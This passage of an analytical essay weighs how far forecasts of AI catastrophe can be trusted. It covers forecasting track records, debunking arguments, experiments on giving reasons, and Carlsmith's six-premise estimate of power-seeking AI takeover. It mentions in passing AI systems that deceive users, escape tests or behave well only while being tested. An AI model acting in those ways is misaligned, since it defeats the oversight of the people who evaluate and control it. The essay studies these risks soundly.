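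Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) reports that he puts the probability of an AI takeover in that year at about 10%. If a takeover would require AI that powerful, the two figures imply roughly a 30% chance of takeover if such AI arrives. A good record of forecasting benchmarks would support the one-in-three estimate, but it would provide very little evidence about the 30%.

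Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil also disagree about both AI's timing and its motives in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, and Erdil gives about 20%. They separately disagree about how well such AI would treat people, and how much it matters that today's AI mostly seems nice. By 2029, we will know who was closer on the date, but that won't settle which of them understands AI's motives better.

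Timing affects danger indirectly, since fast progress leaves less time for safety work. Christiano had said an Olympiad gold would raise his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. A forecaster who is right about speed is therefore right about one part of the problem. Better evidence about the rest would come from a forecaster's numerical predictions of how often new models would deceive their users or escape from tests.

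### Forecasters with a score and no explanation

AI systems are now a good example of forecasters that people can trust without understanding. The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments that compare AI bots with ten professional human forecasters. According to Metaculus, typical questions in spring 2026 were how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. The organisers hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them.

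*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
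| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap could easily be luck. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The choice of bots also mattered. The team in the table included only the ten best, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

Before its own bots give a probability, Metaculus asks them to describe the current situation and how the answer could turn out to be yes or no, so the bots aren't completely opaque. But someone who wants to know about next quarter's car deliveries doesn't need to know whether what the bot wrote produced the number. They can sensibly use a top bot's forecast because of its score, much as the harbour town uses the old fisherman's forecasts.

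The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, found a similar result on another benchmark in July 2026, described in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that nobody has explored whether the top systems on that benchmark make their own forecasts or just combine prices from prediction markets. The difference hardly matters for questions that have a good market price, but it would matter a great deal for AI catastrophe, because a system that had learned only to find and combine good prices would have none to use.

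Even if a bot forecast independently, its score would come from questions that resolve within months. If a bot with a high score for forecasting car deliveries gave the same 10% probability of AI catastrophe as Kauk's language models, its score would not make that figure reliable.

### Forecasters F and G, and someone who says 50%

Even a very long record may fail to reveal certain mistakes. AI as Normal Technology gives the example of a forecaster who differs from a perfect one only in that he never gives a probability below 1%. Telling the two apart would take a huge number of forecasts, and how many depends on the scoring rule.

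The Brier score squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so it is never worse than 1 on a single question. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and scores closer to zero are better. Someone who says 80% scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't. Someone who says 0% scores minus infinity if the event happens, and no later forecasts can raise their average.

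Narayanan and Kapoor assume that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so F and G differ on only one question in a hundred, and even there the difference is tiny. Averaged over all questions, F leads by about 0.000025 under the logarithmic score and 0.0000003 under the Brier score. Luck changes the score on a single question by about 0.3, and its effect on an average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. Reducing that effect to the size of F's lead therefore takes about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score.

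These totals are so large partly because Narayanan and Kapoor have F and G answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about a hundred thousand questions would be enough under either score. An examiner who used only questions on which G says 1% would need about a thousand. So people could detect G's habit on ordinary rare events, though not on extinctions.

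The example is a much weaker objection to high estimates. Christiano, for instance, puts the chance of an AI takeover within three years near 50% if AI companies don't take steps to prevent it, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026). If a forecaster habitually says 50% about events that really have a 5% chance, a rival who says 5% will score better over ten such questions about 99% of the time. A good public record can therefore show that a forecaster doesn't generally exaggerate this much.

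Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules encourage people to overstate small risks. If someone thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, their best forecast is the average, about 0.5%, which is thousands of times higher than the lower figure. But someone who thinks 30% and 70% are equally likely should forecast 50%, which is less than twice the lower figure, so this incentive can't explain why anyone's estimate is as high as 50%.

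A forecaster could be accurate on every other subject and still exaggerate the risk of AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record on elections who predicts that aliens will land within a year. Even a longer record on elections wouldn't convince anyone to expect aliens.

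## Arguments that intuitions about AI risk come from sources unrelated to the truth

When nobody can check a forecast against results, critics often ask where it came from. They might tell a researcher who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 80% that she believes this because she grew up on science fiction, or because her friends admire people who give high estimates. An AI company employee who says 1% may hear that he is protecting his shares. Both remarks are short versions of a debunking argument, which tries to undermine a belief by explaining how the person came to hold it.

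### From the cause of a belief to its justification

The philosopher Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general form:

1. Causal premise: process X explains why a person believes something.
2. Epistemic premise: process X doesn't track the truth.
3. Conclusion: the person's belief is unjustified.

The clearest example of such an "off track" process is tossing a coin to decide what to believe. Another is a mother's devotion that would lead her to admire whatever her son did. Some theories count her belief that he acted admirably as justified until she learns that devotion caused it. Kahane thinks that on any plausible theory she can't justifiably keep the belief after that, because she then has an undercutting defeater, a reason to doubt that her grounds support it.

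A debunking argument can look like the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of its origin. Kahane mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if they did, Marx gave reasons for those views, and anyone who wants to reject them has to find fault with the reasons. A debunking argument avoids the fallacy because, if it works, it shows only that the person isn't entitled to the belief, which may still be true.

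The causal premise is hard to establish. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that doesn't discredit relativity. According to Kahane, the off-track process must exclude any influence that responds to the truth. So to debunk the researcher's sense of danger, a critic has to show that she would probably have it even if her ten years of work had taught her nothing. It isn't enough to show that a novel first interested her in AI.

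Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, applies this kind of argument to human values. Natural selection favoured ancestors who cared about their children, because parents who did so left more descendants. If there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, and evolution had nothing to do with them, then trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Street considers the objection that reflection can correct our values, and answers that people can assess their values only by using other values, which the same forces have shaped.

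Sharon Street argues that if evolution distorted our value judgments, we can't rely on reflection to correct them, because we would be testing them against other value judgments that are distorted too. Forecasters, by contrast, can compare some of their beliefs about AI with what AI does. But a researcher who checks her sense of doom only against her other feelings about AI has the problem Street describes.

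### Where a sense of doom might come from

In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to explain why estimates of AI risk such as 80% by 2070 made him uneasy. He still took the danger seriously. He put the probability of doom at about 10%, and the Longterm Wiki names him as head of Sentinel, an organisation founded in 2024 to watch for global catastrophes.

Sempere's main worry was that a small, intelligent community had spent years looking for reasons to fear AI, while no community had put the same effort into looking for reasons not to. A member of his forecasting group compared this to Christian apologetics. People who find the case for AI risk absurd have other things to do than spend years refuting it. Those who stay in the debate have an answer to every common objection, so even a fair-minded newcomer will see them win most of the arguments. The same forecaster pointed out that defenders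 of evolution have compiled answers to creationists in much the same way, so the pattern doesn't show that a view is wrong.

Kahane cites a parallel in philosophy. Most philosophers think it would be a mistake to plug into a machine that gave you any pleasant experiences you wanted, and they take this as an objection to the view that only pleasure matters. Many undergraduates disagree, but few of them become philosophers.

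A one-sided search for arguments could mislead even someone who weighs each argument correctly. Suppose each side has 20 considerations to find, and each consideration should shift the odds of catastrophe by a factor of 1.2 in its side's favor. All 40 together would leave the odds unchanged. But if worried researchers have found 15 of theirs and critics only 5, a reader who counts every published consideration will multiply the odds by about six, the same factor the researcher claims for her unspoken sense.

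One reader replied to Sempere that the field is old enough for a one-sided supply of arguments to matter less, because the thousandth argument is harder to find than the tenth and anyone can inspect the ones already found. If one side had found 19 of its 20 arguments and the other 15 of its 20, the distortion would be a factor of about two. But nobody has counted the arguments on each side, and the missing ones can't be counted. The median answer at the Harvard book talk rose by a whole band after an hour spent mainly on the case for alarm. This is some evidence that a one-sided supply moves people, though the arguments may have been good.

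In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then hear that belief repeated by everyone around them. Someone who thinks a technology is that powerful may reasonably fear it. The two also suspect a similar bias among forecasters, because people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. But the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median of only 0.38% for extinction from AI, so their estimates were very low even if this bias raised them.

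In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and related work gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. AI researchers gave 5% for a similar outcome in 2023. Self-selection would produce such a gap, but so would knowing more about the subject or having seen two more years of AI progress.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that claiming a high p(doom) "seems to have become a way to signal one's identity" in that community, though this is an impression they haven't measured. Sempere adds that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the community lives, tend to become more worried. He suspects social pressure, and notes that isolating people from their normal surroundings makes them more receptive to new ideas, true or false. The reader who answered him thought the pressure was stronger outside the community, where worrying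 about AI seemed eccentric.

FutureSearch's forecasters debated the arrival of superhuman AI coders with the AI Futures Project in Berkeley. During 2025, three *AI 2027* authors moved towards FutureSearch's later dates, and in early 2026 two of them moved back towards earlier ones. This is a small piece of evidence that local opinion hadn't fixed their views, at least on timing.

Some worry also comes from people who gain little standing among alignment researchers by expressing it. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a survey in which officials put the probability of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of the respondents had served in the US Defense Department. The officials may still have picked up their concern from the same few researchers.

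The influence of fiction on people's estimates of AI risk is mostly conjecture. Apocalyptic stories do circulate. When a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning in September 2026, Perfil's *Cómo sería el día en el que la IA nos mate* (2026) retold the *AI 2027* scenario as the day AI kills everyone. But showing that such stories raise people's estimates would require comparing otherwise similar people who had and hadn't absorbed them. Fiction may also lower estimates. Sempere's critic found AI takeover hard to take seriously because it sounds like science fiction.

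### Where a sense of safety might come from

People who own shares in AI companies have a financial reason to think AI is safe. Yet Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both have enormous stakes in AI and still give high estimates of the risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Musk has put it as high as 20%, and that Amodei sees a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". A cynic can say that they would give higher figures if they had less money in AI, or that they are advertising how powerful their products are. But if financial interest can explain a 25% estimate as easily as a 1% estimate, pointing to it doesn't show that it produced either one.

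Money could still affect who stays at a company. If frightened employees resign, as the Anthropic researcher in Perfil did, those who remain will be calmer on average even though nobody has changed their mind. Fear also leads some people to join. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano warned of losing control of AI "in the very near term" while announcing that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team. We can't tell from two cases which effect is larger.

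Income may also bias alignment researchers' estimates of the risk. A reader of the 2021 dialogues observed that many people's jobs and funding depend on Yudkowsky's arguments being false, because those arguments imply that much alignment work is useless. The same jobs would be hard to fund if AI were plainly safe. Any such bias probably pushes researchers towards seeing AI risk as a serious but solvable problem, and away from estimates like 1% or 99%.

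There is better evidence that people tend to expect things to stay normal. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that AI researchers were drawn to the field by an exaggerated idea of AI's power, since such people should have expected too much progress.

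The habit can be corrected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a spring 2026 survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028. The median expert said 2030 and the public 2037. But these forecasts concern only the speed of progress, and someone can expect rapid progress and still feel safe for reasons unrelated to habit.

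Experience with AI that isn't strong enough to be dangerous also makes some people calm about the risk. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for three years without seeing anything alarming has good evidence about that chatbot, but perhaps little about much stronger systems. The epistemic premise is therefore only half true here. Sempere's critic thought that people who reason from weak systems wrongly treat reasons to expect danger later as reasons to expect no danger ever.

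Pessimists have a similar problem, since intuitions based on imaginary AI systems may be no more reliable than those based on weak ones. Sempere thought that many early arguments for AI risk came from imagining either an idealised mathematical reasoner or a vastly improved Eurisko, an early AI program. Neither works much like deep learning, and he wasn't sure which of the old worries still applied.

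The remaining suggestion, that people feel safe because the alternative is too horrible, is as speculative as the one about fiction. Some people may even enjoy the horror. The Center for Applied Rationality ran workshops for people in this community, and Sempere quotes a cofounder who said it had always "fetishized the end of the world", partly to feel important, though this is one former insider's memory of one organisation.

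### What a debunking argument leaves behind

Where the researcher got her three stated reasons doesn't determine whether they are good. Even if a frightening novel gave her the idea that a deceptive system would behave well under testing, her colleague can still ask whether it would. Kahane allows for this by distinguishing a person who starts with a badly caused belief and later finds good reasons for it from a person whose supposed reasons are products of the same bias. The second person's reasons may still happen to be good, and someone else could justifiably believe the conclusion because of them.

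Stating his reasons only partly protects the colleague from error. He still has no formula for turning his three reasons into 40%, and his list may be lopsided in the way Sempere feared. But he can ask a critic to add missing reasons, which he couldn't do if he had only a feeling.

If her unspoken sense were entirely off track, her probability would return to 40%. More often, a critic will show only that it might be off track. Kahane thinks that when off-track influences explain only some of our beliefs, and we can roughly gauge how much, the result should be "a proportional lowering of justification". A probability can drop steeply as a result. Her sense was as strong as a medical test that catches 90% of cases and gives a false alarm in 15% of healthy people. Suppose there is an even chance that the test kit is faulty and comes up positive 90% of the time for everyone. The false-alarm rate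 is then 52.5%, so a positive result multiplies the odds by only 1.7 instead of 6. Likewise, if there is an even chance that her surroundings would have given her the feeling anyway, her 80% should fall to about 53%.

Choosing the size of such a discount is difficult. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* describes a forecaster whose model of 11 claims gave 37.5%. This seemed far too high to the forecaster, who then allowed for biases and other factors outside the model and arrived at 3.38%. The adjustment divided the odds by about 17, a far bigger change than the one from 40% to 80%. A year later the estimate was 17.42%, partly because the forecaster had changed some of the 11 probabilities. A discount that large needs evidence beyond a feeling that the first answer was too high, because that feeling is also an intuition.

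Someone who has only the debunked intuition will find it harder to choose a new estimate. Proving that the employee's 1% came from his shares provides no evidence of catastrophe, so it doesn't justify moving to 50%. The supposedly neutral figure also depends on how one divides the possibilities. Splitting the probability equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe gives 50% each, while splitting it equally among extinction, a disaster people recover from, and no disaster gives a third each.

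Someone who stops trusting his intuition about AI risk could go back to what he believed before he had it. But Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts of AI catastrophe mostly reflect the beliefs people had when they entered the field, and those beliefs may have come from the same sources as the intuition. If so, he has reason to suspend judgment, either by declining to give a number or by giving a very wide range. Either would honestly report his evidence, though he may still have to decide what to do.

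### When both sides are suspect

Kahane warns that a debunking argument can undermine more beliefs than its user intended. If neither the researcher's sense of doom nor an optimist's sense of safety tracks the truth, both should be set aside. Letting them offset each other gives the same result only if they are equally strong. Suppose the starting probability is 40%, her sense multiplies the odds by six, and his divides them by 20. Applying both gives about 17%, while setting both aside leaves 40%. Applying both would make sense if the two senses were biased but still responded to the actual risk, which a successful debunking argument shows they don't.

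Narayanan and Kapoor examine only the reasons forecasters might overestimate the risk. They grant that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate it, but find those less persuasive and leave them out. They defend this by saying that high estimates are being used to justify restricting people's freedom, so those who want the restrictions must answer charges of bias. This may be a fair rule for governments, but it doesn't help someone who wants the most accurate probability, because a bias towards underestimating the risk would distort that just as much.

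Sempere was more willing to apply the argument to himself. He described his post as largely a reaction to a worldview he had met between 2016 and 2019 and had not fully digested. He also wanted to give weight to his gut feeling, and thought it might be better to trust his unease than the reasons he had found for it, since putting it into words could lead to rationalisation. His 10% therefore rests partly on unstated grounds, as her 80% does, and her friends could ask whether bad experiences at a rationality camp had caused his unease.

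Kahane says that the origin of a belief matters most when no further reasons can be given for it, which is why unstated grounds are so vulnerable to arguments about where they came from. The researcher's colleague can test her claim about deceptive systems without knowing anything about her friends. But his only reason to trust her unspoken sense was that it seemed to come from ten years of experience. Once he suspects that it came from her friends, he has no other grounds to examine.

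The critic can't easily prove his story either. For evolutionary explanations, Kahane thinks it may be enough to make the off-track story significantly more plausible than the alternative. In this case, if engineers who had watched the same proposals fail but had never belonged to her circle reported the same sense of how the next ones would fail, her friends' influence would be a much less likely explanation for it.

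## What stating reasons does to accuracy

Nuño Sempere suspected that putting his unease about AI forecasts into words might lead him to rationalise it. Psychologists have tested similar worries. In some experiments, people who gave reasons made less accurate judgments than people who didn't, while in others they were more accurate or about the same.

The results differ partly because "giving reasons" covers several activities. Suppose the colleague asks the researcher to write down why she says 80%. She could introspect to find out what causes her feeling about AI. She could build an argument from whatever best supports 80%. Or she could search for reasons to think 80% is wrong. These activities can affect accuracy differently, so an experiment on one is weak evidence about the others.

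### Asking what causes a feeling

The best-known evidence against giving reasons comes from *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), which compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with the ratings of trained experts. Some students first analysed why they felt as they did about each jam, while the others just tasted them. Those who only tasted agreed fairly well with the experts, with a correlation of 0.55 according to Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis*. Those who analysed their feelings agreed much less.

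Wilson and Schooler think people often don't know why they like something. When they have to explain, they pick out whatever is easy to notice and put into words, then change their preference to fit. For example, a student might find a jam's lumps easier to describe than its flavour, and mark down a jam she had enjoyed.

In a second experiment, 243 students read about nine psychology courses, and students who had already taken the courses served as the experts. One group wrote down reasons for and against taking the courses. Another rated whether each piece of information made them more or less likely to enrol. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who had only read the descriptions. AcaWiki's *Thinking Too Much* reports that writing reasons did less harm than rating everything. Rating everything seems to have made students treat important and trivial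 information more alike.

There is no fact about which jam is best, so Wilson and Schooler had to use other people's opinions as their standard. Their explanation also depends on the first preference being a good one. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) explicitly assume that people left to themselves often form satisfactory preferences. If someone starts with a bad preference, changing it may be an improvement. The jam experiment therefore can't show that the researcher should leave her 80% estimate unexamined, unless she already has grounds to think her feeling about AI is a good guide.

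Describing something can also interfere with recognising it. In 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery and had some of them describe the robber in writing. Those people were later worse than the others at picking him out of eight photographs. This fits Polanyi's view that we lose sight of a face when we turn our attention to its details.

Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories. Volunteers watched a 44-second video, then spent five minutes either describing the robber in it or listing countries and capitals. During the study, one laboratory noticed that the instructions had two tasks in the wrong order, so 22 of the laboratories reran the experiment with the order corrected. Comparing the two versions showed that the order made a large difference.

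| When people described the robber | Fall in correct identifications in 1990 | Fall in the replication | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the video, with a delay before the photographs | 22 points | 4 points | 1 to 7 points |
| After a 20-minute delay, just before the photographs | 25 points | 16 points | 12 to 20 points |

The effect is real but can be small. Alogna and colleagues leave open whether describing the robber distorted people's memories or just made them less willing to choose. Among people who answered wrongly, those who had described him were less likely to pick an innocent man and more likely to say that the robber wasn't in the lineup. He was always in the lineup, so this caution could only reduce the number of correct answers.

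### Arguing for an answer

Predictions have right answers, so they are a better comparison than judgements of jam. *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful* describes an experiment in which Halberstadt and Levine (1999) had self-described basketball experts predict the eight games in one round of the American college championship, in 1995 and 1996. They told one group to analyse each game and list three reasons for its prediction, and the other to go with its gut feeling and avoid drawn-out analysis.

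| Who predicted | Correct |
|---|---|
| Experts who listed reasons | 65.2% |
| Experts who used their gut feeling | 70.4% |
| Betting market | 78.1% |

The two groups' accuracy differed by less than half a game in eight. Halberstadt and Levine suggested two explanations. Thinking of reasons may bring to mind details about particular teams, which draw attention away from the teams' overall records. Or experienced fans may have an automatic skill that conscious thought disrupts, as it can for a cyclist. The first explanation supports intuition less, because if it is right, the fans who listed reasons would have done better by paying more explicit attention to past results. The betting market also outperformed the fans who relied on gut feeling by more than those fans outperformed the ones who listed reasons.

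Giving reasons made the basketball fans less accurate even though they considered themselves experts, which makes it harder to say that only novices are affected. According to AcaWiki, though, analysing reasons didn't change the decisions of people who knew more about their own attitudes.

The type of task may matter more. In *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, McMackin and Slovic (2000) found that explicit reasoning made people's judgments worse on a task they classed as intuitive and better on one they classed as analytic. In a later experiment, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, people who had to justify how they reached their judgments were no more or less accurate. They were less confident, but only on the occasions when they had to give a justification. Deciding whether forecasting catastrophe is an intuitive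 or analytic task may therefore not be enough to predict how stating reasons affects its accuracy.

Reconsidering a forecast can make it less accurate even when nobody asks for reasons. In *Going with your Gut*, Singleton, Reade and Brown followed 150 people who forecast the scores of all 380 English Premier League football matches in the 2017/18 season. When people revised a forecast before a match, they tended to make it worse, partly because they changed the number of goals by too much. But the forecasters chose which predictions to revise, so this wasn't a controlled test.

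### Looking for reasons against it

The clearest benefit comes from looking for reasons to doubt an answer. People are usually overconfident about general knowledge. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) set out to explain studies in which people were right about 75% of the time when they said they were 90% sure, and about 80% of the time when they said they were certain.

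Koriat and colleagues gave 73 volunteers questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines lived in ancient India or ancient Rome. They first answered ten, giving a probability between 50% and 100% that each answer was right. For ten more, they had to write down every reason they could find for and against both answers before choosing. Their calibration improved markedly, and most of the overconfidence that remained was in answers they gave at least a 90% chance.

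A second experiment, with 200 people, distinguished between the kinds of reason. Each person chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons, and then gave a probability.

| What people wrote | Effect on calibration |
|---|---|
| The best reason for their answer | None |
| The best reason against their answer | Clear improvement |
| One reason for and one against | Slight improvement, possibly due to chance |

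Koriat and colleagues think that people already have reasons for their answer in mind, so writing one down adds nothing. People found it much harder to produce reasons against their own answer. Of the 66 people who had to give a reason against their answer, 11 mostly or only wrote reasons in favour. When people gave one of each, the reason against often only qualified the reason for. A forecaster who adds a token objection to the end of a long argument may therefore gain little from the objection.

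*Categorical Confidence* (1983), from the same research firm, suggests a less encouraging interpretation of even this result. People may simply take a request for contrary reasons as a hint to lower their numbers. Koriat and colleagues' own figures are consistent with this, since people who wrote down stronger reasons against an answer were no less confident in it than people who wrote down weaker ones. Writing contrary reasons seems to have lowered people's confidence overall without helping them tell which answers deserved less.

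The method doesn't always work on professionals either. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), lawyers stated a goal for one of their cases and how likely they were to achieve it. Some also had to think of reasons why they might fail, but this did not improve their calibration. Like the researcher, the lawyers were making forecasts about their own work, whereas the participants in Koriat's experiments had no personal stake in questions like the one about the Sabines.

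### Explaining yourself to other people

Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review defined accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs, feelings or actions to others. Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview that accountability almost always changes how people make decisions, though not always for the better.

*Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* distinguishes three responses to accountability. People who know their audience's view and haven't committed to a position tend to move towards that view. People who don't know what the audience thinks try to anticipate objections from several directions, which makes their thinking more flexible. People who have already committed to a position mostly defend it.

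When a well-known forecaster is asked to explain her p(doom), she has usually published it and knows what her readers think. Those conditions encourage her to defend the number or please her readers. It would be better to tell her, before she studies the question, that she will have to explain her estimate to people whose opinions she doesn't know. This would be hard to do with someone who has already worked on alignment for ten years.

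Between 2014 and 2015, Tetlock's research team, the Good Judgment Project, tested accountability in a forecasting tournament with 1,850 volunteers and up to 137 questions about world events. The team judged some forecasters only by their accuracy and others by their process, which meant how actively they worked on the questions and how other forecasters rated their written explanations. It judged a third group by both, weighted equally.

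The team averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better. The average scored 0.28 for the group judged by accuracy, 0.33 for the group judged by process, and 0.30 for the group judged by both. Individual forecasters' scores differed only slightly between the accuracy and process groups. But the process group wrote more persuasive explanations. Readers changed their own forecasts after 10.6% of the explanations they saw from it, compared with 8.2% for the accuracy group. When readers changed a forecast, it became more accurate 85% of the time, whichever group the explanation came from.

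The experiment suggests that rewarding people for explaining well makes them better at explaining, but not necessarily at forecasting. It doesn't show that writing explanations makes forecasts worse, because forecasters in every group could write them. The accuracy group's advantage also grew over the season as its members learned how their forecasts had turned out. Nobody can reward accuracy this way for p(doom), so holding the researcher to account for her 80% means judging her process.

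*Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, reports that accountability generally didn't help on tasks that depended heavily on chance or were politically charged, and sometimes made performance worse. Forecasting an AI catastrophe may well have both features.

### What accurate forecasters write

Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, used software to analyse nearly 100,000 short explanations written by forecasters in tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. They looked for references to past cases and for signs that the writer had weighed opposing views.

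One forecasting question asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile between June and September 2019. One forecaster wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017. Karvetski and colleagues expected forecasters who used past cases, as the second did, to be more accurate over many questions, and they were. The correlation between accuracy and the use of past cases was 0.32 among volunteers in the Good Judgment Project and 0.18 among paid online workers in another tournament.

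Accurate forecasters also tended to weigh considerations that supported different conclusions, which Karvetski and colleagues describe as writing more "howevers". Among the online workers, this had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy. Adding reasons on the same side, or writing more "moreovers", had a correlation of only 0.11, about the same as the length of the explanation. By this measure, Yudkowsky's list in *AGI Ruin* gains little from having 43 points instead of 10, and the same would be true of an equally long list of reasons to be calm.

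These correlations are modest, since even a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between forecasters. They also don't show that writing a certain way makes anyone more accurate, because careful people may both forecast well and mention past cases. The tournament's random assignments provide better evidence. Training that included the use of past cases made people more accurate, and so did working in teams whose members had to justify their forecasts to one another. But the training covered other skills too, and team members also shared information.

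Karvetski and colleagues also found evidence that introspection is unreliable. In one year, forecasters ticked a box to say whether they had considered similar past cases. Their answers correlated only 0.29 with what the software detected in their explanations, and predicted accuracy less well than the software did. If people can't reliably report whether they used a method they have just learned, the researcher may not be able to say what ten years of experience contributed to her 80% estimate.

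The explanations were also very short, averaging 73 words among the online workers. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* points out that nearly all tournaments set at least 30 questions, so forecasters struggle to spend ten hours on any one. We don't know whether the same patterns would appear in the long essays people write about AI risk.

### Which of these tasks a p(doom) resembles

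The students had eaten jam before, and the basketball fans had presumably seen many games, so their gut feelings were accurate enough for analysis to make them worse. The researcher has had no such practice with AI catastrophes, so by Kahneman and Klein's standard she has less accuracy to lose by analysing her feeling about catastrophe than the fans had by analysing their predictions.

Her judgments about individual alignment proposals are different because she has seen many of those proposals fail. Having to list reasons first might make her worse at spotting the next failure. To test this skill, the colleague should ask for her verdict before asking her to explain it.

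Forecasting catastrophe looks more like an analytic task than an intuitive one. It involves technical progress, company behaviour and government decisions, which nobody can take in at a glance as they would a face. Some experimental evidence also suggests that reasoning helps most with new or unusual tasks, and that its advantage fades as the task becomes routine. But even if reasoning is the best method available for estimating p(doom), it may not be a good one. Psychologists can show that reasoning works on an analytic task only because they know the correct answers, which nobody has for p(doom).

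A p(doom) is closest in form to Koriat's questions, since there are two possible outcomes and the forecaster gives a probability. Looking for contrary reasons would probably move people towards 50% from both sides. The researcher would look for reasons to expect safety and might drop from 80% to 70%. An optimist who says 1% is 99% sure there will be no catastrophe, so he would look for reasons to expect one and might rise to 5%. These changes would improve the forecasts only if both people were overconfident. Koriat and colleagues could check that their volunteers were, but nobody can check it here. If the true risk is tiny, the optimist's forecast will get worse.

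Tournament questions are closer in subject, but they usually resolve within a year and often have obvious past cases. Past cases were among the best signs of accuracy in Karvetski's data, and forecasters of AI catastrophe lack them most of all. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, examined forecasts made 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, much nearer to the time span of a p(doom). They chose slow-moving matters such as nuclear proliferation to give the forecasters a fair chance, but AI may develop fast.

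The evidence is therefore weak for both sides. The jam experiment is poor support for an unexplained 80%, because it tested judgments of a familiar taste and the researcher is forecasting something unprecedented. Giving the best reason for an answer did not help Koriat's volunteers, so it is unclear why writing out her case would make the researcher more accurate. The argument for having her look for reasons against her number is somewhat better, because people often neglect contrary evidence and she has no obvious protection from that habit. If she writes down 80% before she starts, she can compare it with her second estimate.

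## Overall estimates against estimates built from premises

The researcher who says 80% could make a second estimate by splitting catastrophe into steps, judging how likely each one is, and multiplying. Some people trust this kind of estimate more than an overall one because they can see what went into it. Others think the method often produces numbers that are far too low.

### Carlsmith's six premises

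The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Joe Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) considers AI that makes and carries out plans, understands what it could achieve by gaining power over people, and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. Carlsmith gives probabilities for six claims about such AI, judging each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

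| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such AI at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
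| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit the list, such as one that begins when somebody builds dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity.

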